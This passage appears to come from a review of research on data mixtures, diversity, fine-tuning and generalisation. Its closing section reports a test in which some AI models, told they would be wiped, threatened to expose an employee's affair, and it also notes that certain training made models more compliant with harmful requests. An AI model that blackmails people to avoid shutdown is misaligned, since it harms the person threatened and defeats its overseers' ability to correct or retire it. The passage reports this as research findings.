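Xu and Zheng also fitted more flexible curves, which put the best shares at 9.9% for ciphers, 15.9% for operations, 15.0% for logic, 26.0% for counterfactual problems and 35.1% for puzzles. These shares happen to add up to about 102%, which is close to a possible mixture, but nothing required them to. If two domains had each done best at 70%, no mixture could have given both their best share.

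A more basic problem is that raising one domain's share means lowering another's, and the effect depends on which one is lowered. Models trained on two mixtures with almost the same share of operations, 11.0% and 11.2%, scored 72.8 and 79.1 on operations. The first mixture had 37% counterfactual problems and 27% puzzles, while the second had 9% and 45%. Each domain's curve averages over such differences, so the best share it shows depends on which mixtures the researchers used.

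To find a joint optimum, they fitted a surface for each domain that predicts its accuracy from all five shares. The flat point of every surface was a saddle. Like a mountain pass, a saddle is the highest point along some directions and the lowest along others, so it is not a best mixture. However, 42 mixtures are too few to estimate each surface's 15 terms precisely enough to tell a saddle from a nearly flat region. The small differences among the moderate mixtures suggest that much of the region is nearly flat, in which case the exact optimum would matter little.

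They did train on one mixture chosen from the fitted curves, with 9.7% ciphers, 11.8% operations, 15.8% logic, 30.4% counterfactual problems and 32.3% puzzles. After mid-training it averaged 58.2, compared with 56.3 for equal shares. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning it averaged 69.6, compared with 66.1. The final difference has a p-value of about 0.05 before any correction for multiple comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

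The shares don't obviously explain the gain either. The largest difference was on logic, where the chosen mixture had a final score of 75.9 and equal shares had 60.8, even though the chosen mixture contained less logic data. On ciphers, the chosen mixture also had a smaller share and, as expected, scored lower, with 63.0 against 72.0.

### Whether fine-tuning repairs an uneven mixture

Xu and Zheng compared two mixtures through the later stages of training. The lopsided mixture was 72.3% ciphers, 15.7% puzzles and 12.0% logic, with no operations or counterfactual problems. The balanced mixture had 20% of each domain. Both models then received the same fine-tuning data, balanced across types of rule.

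| Training | Average | Ciphers | Operations | Logic | Counterfactual | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.3 | 6.8 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 83.6 | 3.6 |
| Lopsided mid-training | 36.6 | 38.1 | 33.2 | 54.5 | 45.6 | 11.6 |
| Balanced mid-training | 56.3 | 51.1 | 77.2 | 59.3 | 81.2 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 64.1 | 66.0 | 88.8 | 59.2 | 86.4 | 20.0 |
| Lopsided, then fine-tuning | 64.8 | 70.0 | 94.0 | 53.2 | 85.6 | 21.2 |
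| Balanced, then fine-tuning | 64.8 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 66.0 | 81.6 | 20.8 |

Lopsided mid-training cut accuracy on counterfactual problems from 83.6 to 45.6. A control run, mid-trained on the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu with none of the five domains, scored even lower, at 29.2. This casts doubt on the missing data as the cause and suggests that at least part of the decline is drift, in which further training on other text makes a model worse at skills it is no longer trained on. On operations, the control fell only to 45.6 while the lopsided model fell to 33.2, so drift alone may not explain that decline.

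The smaller model did not collapse on counterfactual problems either. After mid-training on the same lopsided mixture, it scored 90.5 on them, about the same as before, but its accuracy on operations fell from 60.0 to 44.4.

Fine-tuning then erased a gap of almost 20 points between the two averages. Fine-tuning without any mid-training gave 64.1, so even the balanced mixture had added less than a point by then. After reinforcement learning, the averages were almost equal, at 65.9 for the lopsided model and 66.1 for the balanced one.

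Scores still differed by domain, but the pattern does not suggest that leaving domains out of mid-training did lasting harm. The lopsided model was ahead by 8 points on operations and 4 on counterfactual problems, the two domains it had missed, and 12.8 points behind on logic, which it had seen. After reinforcement learning, the gap on logic shrank to 4 points and a gap of 6.8 opened on puzzles. The standard deviation between seeds was mostly 2 to 3 points, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

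A second experiment seems to show the opposite. Xu and Zheng took the models trained on 24 of the mixtures and fine-tuned them on extra data from neglected domains. The amount added for each domain was proportional to how far its share had fallen below 60%. This raised 116 of the 120 results, by 4.3 points on average. Fine-tuning on a balanced set of the same size raised all 120, by 4.2 points.

They then compared every pair of domains within each model, 240 pairs in all, and counted a gap as closed if it narrowed by at least 5 points. Neither kind of fine-tuning closed any. In the lopsided model, for example, operations trailed logic by 21.3 points before the extra data and by 16.9 afterwards, a narrowing of only 4.4 points.

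The zero is less serious than it sounds, partly because much of the gap between two domains reflects how difficult they are. Even the balanced model scored 81.2 on counterfactual problems and 12.5 on puzzles after mid-training, and no amount of balancing the mixture would make those scores equal. The rule for distributing extra data could also shift one domain relative to another by only about 7 points, so the threshold was hard to reach.

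Xu and Zheng tested a stronger remedy on six mixtures, giving all the fine-tuning data to the most neglected domain. This closed 12 of 60 gaps between domains but roughly halved the average gain, from 4.3 points to 2.3.

The gap between the best and worst of the 24 models on the same domain is a better measure of lasting effects. On operations, the gap was 44.7 points before the extra fine-tuning and 42.5 after it. On counterfactual problems, it shrank from 38.5 to 36.2. By this measure, most of the mixture's effect remained.

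However, the two experiments gave different results for fine-tuning the same lopsided model. After fine-tuning on balanced data, it scored 94.0 on operations in the first experiment and 41.6 in the second. Its average in the second experiment was 41.4, about 19 points below the balanced model's 60.3, whereas the first experiment showed no deficit. According to the methods description, both procedures used the same data mix and number of tokens, with three passes through the data. Xu and Zheng don't explain the discrepancy. It affects all the evidence about unclosed gaps, because that evidence comes from the second procedure.

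Reinforcement learning ran for only 200 steps and added between 1 and 2.3 points. Longer runs were unstable. It closed none of the 60 gaps, by the 5-point standard, for six mixtures that also went through the extra fine-tuning. A longer or better-designed stage might do more.

### Breadth and capacity in multilingual models

Researchers can test competition for capacity more cleanly with languages than with domains, because they can count languages and choose how many to include. Adding languages often makes a model worse at the ones it already covered, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. If languages compete for capacity, this effect should be smaller in models with more capacity.

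*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the number of experts in mixture-of-experts models. A normal transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model stores several versions of this block, called experts, and a router chooses which of them each token passes through. In these models, the router chose one expert per token, so adding experts increases what the model can store with little extra computation per token. For example, a model with 32 experts that uses 190 million parameters for each token stores about 2.2 billion in total.

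The team trained 64 models with 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts, on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, at four sizes between 93 million and 590 million active parameters (those in use for any one token). For each of the same 12 languages, they compared the models' losses after the same number of training tokens in that language. English made up 19.4% of the 12-language mixture but 5.7% of the 200-language one, so the 200-language model needed about 3.4 times as many total tokens to train on as much English. The comparison therefore measures how much sharing a model with other languages raises the loss, apart from any increase caused by having less data in each.

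| Experts | Extra loss from 200 languages instead of 12 | Equivalent rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.0648 | 6.7% |
| 16 | 0.0321 | 3.3% |
| 32 | 0.0135 | 1.4% |

With 32 experts, the penalty was 83% smaller than with one. The learning rate in these runs depended on the number of experts, so the team repeated all 64 runs with a fixed learning rate. In the repeated runs, the penalty fell from 0.0708 with one expert to −0.0003 with 32, which is no measurable penalty. The main results are probably more representative, because the fixed rate gave a higher loss in all nine configurations where the team compared the two approaches.

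The effect remained large when the seed or the set of languages changed. For models with 190 million active parameters, 32 experts reduced the penalty by 84%, 83% and 66% across three seeds. With two other sets of 12 languages, the reductions were 77% and 93%.

This agrees with the theory's account of capacity, as does the timing. In the largest models, the broader mixture at first gave a lower loss on the 12 languages, and gave a higher loss only later in training. This reversal took about 2.7 times as much computation with 32 experts as with one. A plausible explanation is that other languages help while the model has trained on little of the target language, and that competition for capacity matters more once it has trained on a lot.

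It is less clear how the extra capacity helps. Dag and colleagues found no consistent link between the benefits and how strongly the choice of expert depended on language, so the experts may not help by dividing the languages among themselves. In the team's implementation, models with 32 experts also took 1.69 times as many hours of processor time as those with one.

As in the logic experiment, the average hid differences, this time between languages. The study calculated how much computation a model with 32 experts, trained on 200 languages, would need to match a version trained on 50. Matching the average loss on the original 50 languages would take 1.92 times as much computation, but 32 of them would still have a higher loss than before. A configuration in which none of the 50 had a higher loss would take 2.32 times as much.

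The results for loss also held on only some tasks. On a grammar test, extra experts helped more with 200 languages than with 12, as they did for loss. On HellaSwag and a similar test, XStoryCloze, they helped less with 200 languages. These comparisons kept total training tokens fixed, so the models with 200 languages were trained on less text in each language, which may explain some of the difference.

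### Training with a fitted mixture

In the experiments with logic problems and languages, researchers compared mixtures they had picked to span a range. Shukor and colleagues instead calculated the best shares with a mixing law and trained large models on them. They fitted their additive law to small models trained on the seven domains of SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions and answers. They then trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each.

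One mixture minimised the predicted average loss over the seven domains. Another minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset of instructions and answers that was not part of the training data. A third gave every domain an equal share, and the fourth kept SlimPajama's original proportions.

| Mixture | CORE | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 |
| Fitted to the average of the seven domains | 56 | 32 | 60 |
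| Equal shares | 53 | 30 | 46 |
| Original proportions | 52 | 25 | 51 |

CORE is the median score on a group of varied tasks, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The mixture fitted to OpenHermes scored best on all three measures. Each fitted mixture also gave the lowest loss on its own target, as the law predicted.

The benefits were uneven. On the six other benchmarks the team reported, the four models scored within 3 points of one another, and on WinoGrande all four scored 65. Shukor and colleagues trained only one model per mixture, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the differences on MMLU and BoolQ are large enough to suggest that the choice of mixture mattered.

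Equal shares did worse than both fitted mixtures on all three measures in the table. An even split among the available sources doesn't necessarily prepare a model well for a wide range of tasks, because it depends on how someone divided the text into domains. If Wikipedia were two domains instead of one, equal shares would give it about twice as much weight. Choosing a target made the mixture more useful here, much as choosing benchmarks did in Apple's document selection experiments.

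These models give little information about extreme mixtures. Shukor and colleagues report fitting their laws on mixtures in which every domain had at least a 10% share. With seven domains, that would limit any one of them to 40%, so the small models would not have been trained on mixtures in the range where accuracy fell in the logic experiment. A law fitted this way can still be a good guide to moderate mixtures. In the team's tests, fitting one accurately required only about 10 to 20 different mixtures, which takes much less computation than trying many mixtures at full size.

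### More children, the same number of words

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, studied variety at a much smaller scale. They trained models with 17 million parameters on 100,000 words each, taken from transcripts in BabyView, a collection of recordings from the child's point of view during everyday life at home. Feng and Frank estimate that a child hears roughly 10 million to 100 million words in early development.

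They first trained separate models on the speech around each of 16 children. All 16 models predicted new speech from around their own child better than speech from around other children, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of test words that were absent from the model's training data. Such words include names, household terms and transcription errors. A simple program that predicts each word from the previous four produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes, with a correlation of 0.91. The specialisation was therefore mostly in vocabulary and common phrases.

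The next experiment kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. Drawing the words from more children improved prediction of test speech pooled across homes. The loss fell by 0.124 bits per word for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of children, or about 0.36 bits per word between 1 child and 18.

This benefit comes from breadth, but also from resemblance to the test. The test speech came from many homes, so adding homes brought the training words closer to the test words, and the improvement closely followed that match. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that a target spread over several domains calls for training data from several of them. Testing whether variety helps beyond improving the match would require test speech from homes that contributed to none of the training sets.

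Grammar showed no clear trend with the number of children (p = 0.28) on Zorro, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. A possible reason comes from Dai and Zheng's theory, in which domains share their common skills and differ in their rare ones. English grammar is much the same in every home, so 100,000 words from one family may teach it about as well as the same number from 18, while each family's names and household words have to come from that family. But this result doesn't show that variety has no effect on grammar, and models trained on so few words may be too weak to reveal one.

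## Fine-tuning on few, many, narrow or varied examples

A fine-tuning set is small enough for developers to choose its examples one at a time. Many selection methods favour hard examples, on the theory that a model learns little from examples it can handle easily. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested this idea on two open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and found that choosing at random often worked as well or better. Their explanation is that hard examples come from a restricted part of the dataset, while a random sample represents all of it.

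### Hard examples and representative ones

They tried five measures of difficulty. Perplexity is high if the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer over several passes through the data, and variability is how much that probability changes between passes. Low confidence or high variability marks an example as hard. Variance of gradients measures how much an example's gradient changes during training. Pointwise V-usable information compares a model fine-tuned on questions and answers with one fine-tuned on the answers alone, and counts an example as hard if the question does little to help the model predict the answer.

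The models then trained on the hardest 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets: Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA. Of the five measures of difficulty, variability did well on Social IQa and variance of gradients did well on the other two, but none reliably beat picking examples at random. Scores levelled off by the time the models had half of the data, so a large part of each dataset was redundant.

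To measure how well a subset represents the full dataset, Pandia and colleagues take the model's internal representation of each example before fine-tuning and sort the examples into clusters by similarity. If P(j) is the proportion of the full dataset in cluster *j*, and Q(j) the proportion of the subset, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\ln\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\ln\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

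Suppose a dataset has two clusters of equal size, and 90% of the subset comes from the first. M is then 70% from the first cluster and 30% from the second. The first sum is 0.087 and the second is 0.116, so the divergence, which is their average, is about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A subset with a 50:50 split would have a divergence of 0, and one that left out the second cluster would have 0.22. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.69, for two sets with no clusters in common.

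Random samples had the lowest average divergence on every dataset, with both models and at every subset size. Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90, so more representative subsets tended to give more accurate models.

These correlations probably overstate the effect of coverage, because they pool subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data can't differ much from the full dataset, and it also gives the model more examples to learn from. Divergence and accuracy would therefore be negatively correlated even if coverage had no effect of its own. Comparing subsets of the same size would be a fairer test. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether the relationship is causal.

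The measure also depends on how closely a subset matches the dataset's proportions, not only on which subjects it includes. If a dataset is 90% arithmetic and 10% history, a subset split evenly between them has a divergence of 0.10, even though it includes both.

### Why selecting for coverage helps more on mixed data

Pandia and colleagues also built a selection method that does not measure difficulty. It sorts the data into as many clusters as there are examples to select, then picks one example at random from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this worked about as well as random selection. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers on many subjects, and tested the results on MMLU, BBH (difficult reasoning problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python functions).

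| Test | Selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| BBH | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| BBH | Coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
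| HumanEval | Coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 45.9 |

Selecting for coverage beat random choice at every size on MMLU, but by 1.4 points at most. The results on the other two tests were mixed. On HumanEval, the score with random choice fell from 36.5 to 31.1 when the sample doubled in size, which suggests that chance can account for differences of several points. Both methods also scored well below training on all the data, so for coding the amount of data seems to have mattered more than the selection method.

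Pandia and colleagues suggest that random sampling is less likely to give a balanced subset when the data is mixed. This should matter most for rare kinds of example. In a random sample of 500, a subject that makes up 5% of the data will usually have between 15 and 35 examples, close to the expected 25. A subject that makes up 0.2% has one example on average, and about 37% of samples will miss it. Taking one example per cluster includes every subject that has its own cluster. A dataset for a single task has fewer such isolated subjects, so it gains less from this method.

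Selecting difficult examples was riskiest when the training set was very small. On BBH, training on the 1% of examples with the highest variability gave a score of 7.5, and training on the 1% with the highest perplexity gave 11.5. At 5%, high-variability examples gave the best BBH score of any method, 49.7. Choosing the hardest example in each cluster was no better than choosing one at random.

### Other measures of diversity

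The simplest alternative is the average distance between the examples' embeddings. But this average can be large even when a dataset contains only two kinds of example, if they form two tight clusters that are far apart.

Leverage scores measure how much a new example would add to a set. If X is a matrix with one row for the embedding of each of the *n* examples already chosen, the leverage score of a new example with embedding *z* is

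$$\ell(z; X) = z^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} z$$

where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose that 90% of the chosen examples point in one direction and 10% in a direction at right angles to it. Ignoring λ, another example of the common kind scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one of the rare kind scores 10. Selecting by leverage therefore pushes the set toward an even split, whereas Jensen-Shannon divergence favours whatever proportions the full dataset has.

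Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, used leverage scores to select web pages for pretraining models with 1.1 billion parameters. The selected text scored 21% higher than a random sample on another measure of diversity, the Vendi score. But average accuracy on seven tests rose by only 0.5 points when they kept half of the text, and by 1.25 points when they kept 40%.

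In *Beyond Scale*, Lee, Miranda and colleagues (2023) propose a diversity coefficient that compares batches of text. They fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model, on each batch and measure how much information each weight carries about the text. The coefficient is the average cosine distance between these measurements across pairs of batches. It was 0.158 for patents, 0.168 for medical abstracts and 0.246 for the Pile, a large collection from many sources.

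They conjecture that the coefficient can help developers build useful datasets, but don't test this by training models on more and less diverse data. A higher value can't always be better, because random tokens scored highest, at 0.404. The value also depends on how the batches are built. Five sources combined had a coefficient of 0.294 when each batch came from a single source, but 0.217 when the batches mixed them.

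In *From Macro to Micro* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether measures of diversity predict results. They built many datasets of 10,000 examples each from a pool of 117,000 and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each dataset. A larger language model then compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples. The table gives the correlation between each property of a dataset and the resulting score.

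| Property | Measured on instructions | Measured on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| Proportion of tokens that are distinct | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| Entropy of the tokens | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Average length | −0.21 | 0.73 |

Entropy is high if the text uses many different tokens in fairly equal proportions. It was a reasonable predictor for responses, but length was better. Length may also explain the negative correlation for distinct tokens, since longer texts repeat themselves more. When Li and colleagues kept responses to about 500 tokens, datasets with more varied tokens still gave better models, so length isn't the whole explanation.

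The model that judged the answers had also written all the training responses, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the answers imitate that model. But its verdicts rarely contradicted those of a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo.

### More topics, more examples or more repetition

Li and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed, so they could also test the effect of spreading them over more topics. In lines fitted to the results, going from the fewest topics to the most raised the score by 2.4 points, on a scale where 50 means a tie with the random dataset. Using more tags, which describe features such as a request's subject and intent, raised it by 4.9 points. A greater variety of tokens in the responses raised it by 5.4 points, but a greater variety in the instructions lowered it by 5.5.

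With 30,000 examples, the benefit of more topics fell to 1.5 points and that of more tags to 2.1, perhaps because a larger set already includes most topics and tags. The benefit of varied tokens in responses grew to about 10 points. Varied responses may therefore matter more than varied user requests, though this comes from one pool of data and one way of judging.

Variety may also help by exposing the model to more combinations of familiar parts. A model trained only on sentences in which a cat sees something might fail on one in which somebody sees the cat. *Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows* (2026) tests this kind of compositional generalisation with a model of about 60 million parameters on COGS, a benchmark that requires translating sentences into logical form.

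In the first experiment, both training sets had 4,000 examples. The model scored 34.1% when trained on about 4,000 distinct sentences, chosen to include as many combinations as possible, and 7.9% when trained on 200 distinct sentences repeated 20 times each. The first set also had about 20 times as many distinct sentences, so the higher score may not be due to the extra combinations alone.

When both sets had 200 distinct sentences, choosing sentences for their combinations gave a score of only 3.9%, worse than choosing at random. The selection method had favoured unusual sentences, much as selecting for difficulty does. A third experiment compared random sets of typical sentences whose coverage of combinations differed by about 15 percentage points, and their scores differed by 0.4 points. Increasing the number of distinct sentences from 50 to 4,000, with the total fixed, raised the score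 from 0.7% to 33.2%.

A smaller model showed the same general pattern on three of four other benchmarks. On the fourth, ten times as many distinct examples made no difference, possibly because the model was too small to learn the task. The findings may not apply to large pretrained models, which have already learned much about how words combine.

Repetition can be the better choice for large models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three schedules of 640 updates each for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with long worked reasoning.

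| Distinct examples | Passes | Examples per update | Competition mathematics | Code | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |

Eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000, even on code and science, which were not in the training data. The third schedule did best, and Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that more distinct examples still help. But it also involved processing eight times as much text as either of the others, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation.

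These results are more consistent with the COGS experiments than they first appear. In those experiments, repetition made training runs with 500 to 1,000 distinct sentences more likely to get past near-zero accuracy. It had almost no effect on runs with 4,000 sentences, and runs with very few stayed near zero despite it. Long solutions to 2,500 different problems probably contain enough variety for repetition to help, and they take more than one pass to learn.

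### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method may also change what a model learns from narrow data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules change between training and the test. In the first, the model must combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model must find a route through city streets, using compass directions during training and directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

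In the experiments, an 11-billion-parameter model that takes text and images went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured per step for navigation.

| Task | Before the main training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
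| Navigation, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's performance under new rules in every case, while reinforcement learning improved it. But on the card game, reinforcement learning added only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed on most hands. The very large differences were in navigation, where the model could fail simply by continuing to answer in compass directions.

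Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested that explanation with a similar card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the models used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but in the test they had to use other symbols, such as numbers, which the prompt defined. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, they solved none of the puzzles with renamed commands.

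Lin and colleagues then built a fake test. Its prompt specified the new commands, but the scoring accepted only the old ones. Models solved at least 90% of these puzzles. They could still solve Sokoban but ignored the instructions, which had been the same in every training example and so had carried no information.

The fix was to give the four commands new, random names in each training example and list those names in the prompt. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of renamed commands and three kinds of harder puzzle (a larger grid, two boxes, or both).

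| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed commands | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| Answers only, varied commands | 91% | 88% | 32% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| Worked reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 27% |

Training on varied commands let the model handle new instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, for which it needed worked reasoning. More diverse data therefore made the model more general only with respect to the feature that varied.

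The experiment shows that changing the training data can remove the failure Chu and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning is as good as reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning came from a model that reinforcement learning had already trained on the same tasks. The reinforcement learning baseline was also poor in places, with Llama solving only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles. On card games with five cards instead of four, Llama did better with reinforcement learning (37%) than with varied prompts and worked reasoning (23%). Lin and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its average score on these same tests, which may inflate the results for all of the methods.

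### Transfer from mathematics alone

In a more realistic example of narrow training, Huan and colleagues (2025) trained models only on mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. According to Lin and colleagues' summary of the results, reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved performance elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning.

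Ren and colleagues got a similar result for supervised fine-tuning after one pass through their 20,000 mathematics problems. Scores on mathematics rose a lot, but scores on some other tests barely changed or fell. When they continued to eight passes, scores on several of the other tests recovered and ended above where they had started, so an evaluation after one pass would have been misleading. Training much harder, with a high learning rate that never fell, eventually made the model worse again, even at mathematics.

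They also varied the training data. All the datasets below have about 20,000 examples, and the model is Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same problems, final solution only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Same problems, short human-written solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
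| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Data on a narrow topic can still teach a model something general. Countdown, a simple game of combining given numbers to reach a target, is much narrower than mathematics as a whole. Yet training on Countdown examples with long reasoning improved performance on code and science more than training on ordinary mathematics problems with only the final solutions. Ren and colleagues attribute this to procedures in the long reasoning, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, which are useful in many subjects.

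The benefit depended on the model. Training on Countdown helped InternLM2.5-20B much less, and training on mathematics data with long reasoning gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model little or no benefit. Scores for following instructions also fell after training on Countdown, and the mathematics data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that comparisons have also been unfair because reinforcement learning samples several answers to each problem, while supervised fine-tuning usually gets only one. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using reinforcement learning with eight answers per problem, its average score on twelve other reasoning tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem didn't do as well.

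Hou and colleagues then used more answers to the same problems for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the difference disappeared when they matched the number of correct answers from reinforcement learning, about 39,000. Matching the total number, about 138,000, removed the rest, even though roughly 98,000 of these answers were wrong. They suggest that wrong answers can still contain useful steps.

The source of the answers mattered too. With one answer per problem, the best transfer came from a mixture of 70% answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 30% from the larger Qwen3-14B. With 138,000 answers, a 90:10 mixture did better than reinforcement learning. Most of this data came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that developers can do without reinforcement learning.

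Answer format may also explain some of the original difference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on single answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the model was probably failing to give answers that the scoring program could read. Its deficit of 44.6 points on this test lowers its average over twelve tests by 3.7 points.

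To explain why more answers help, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods in each answer, and found 138. Larger datasets included more rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other subjects. However, they counted a method as present only if it appeared at least 100 times, so a larger dataset would have more methods counted even if the proportions stayed the same. The use of rare methods on new subjects is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that those methods caused the higher scores.

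They also prove a version of the claim for a very simple transformer. In this setting, supervised fine-tuning generalises to new problems only if the methods those problems need are common enough in the training data, while reinforcement learning teaches the model every correct method equally. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning can optimise the exact expected reward, but in practice the model may never try a rare method and so never get a reward for it.

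### Training on one example

Training on a single problem seems to contradict the evidence that variety helps. Wang and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning on one problem can keep improving a model for over a thousand updates. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, found something similar with on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point. If *s* is the prompt plus the text so far, and *y* is the token the student wrote next, the training signal is

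$$A = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid s)$$

A positive value makes the student more likely to write that token again, and a negative value makes it less likely.

The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained in reasoning, averaged 59.1 on three mathematics tests before this training. After 300 updates, it scored 68.5 when trained on one problem and 69.8 when trained on about 17,000. After 1,000 updates, the scores were 68.4 and 72.1. One problem was enough for most of the improvement, but the full dataset's advantage grew with longer training.

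Fu and colleagues explain this by counting states instead of prompts. A state is a prompt plus the part of an answer written so far, so each new answer to the same problem creates thousands of states. They grouped the states from training on the full dataset into 200 clusters by the teacher's internal representations. Answers to a single problem reached 71.5% of the clusters within 300 updates.

With 16 problems on different topics, the student reached 98.9% of the clusters and matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset. Both figures were much lower with 16 problems from a single topic, so variety mattered even though few problems were needed. However, the share of clusters reached counts a single visit to a cluster the same as thousands, so one problem could reach most clusters while providing very little training on many of them.

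Fu and colleagues found that training worked about as well when they replaced the real problems with either an empty question that only prompted the student to start reasoning or ordinary chat requests, about 0.2% of which concerned mathematics. Presumably, the student could produce varied text on its own, and the teacher could correct whatever it wrote.

Reinforcement learning on one problem gets less from the same prompt. The method Fu and colleagues used for comparison samples eight answers and gives answer *i* the signal

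$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the reward *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of the eight are correct, those two get a signal of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing left to learn from. This soon happened for most groups of answers, and over 1,000 updates distillation improved accuracy by more than twice as much. The teacher's probabilities still differed from the student's after the student could solve the problem.

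Both methods start from a model that can already write varied attempts, and distillation also adds what the teacher learned from its own training data. One prompt with one fixed answer is a much narrower dataset. When Fu and colleagues trained the student on fixed sets of 1, 4, 16 or 64 different answers to the same problem, its accuracy rose with each increase in the number of answers.

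## How narrow and varied data affect a model's conduct

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. This matters most for agents, which are models that use tools such as email with little supervision, because an agent can lie, commit sabotage or threaten people while still completing its task. If the training data is narrow, a model that learns to behave well in a few kinds of situation may behave no better in others, while a model that learns one specific kind of bad behaviour may start behaving badly in unrelated situations.

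### Training against blackmail and sabotage

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes acted in seriously harmful ways in fictional tests. In one test, the model handles email for an organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

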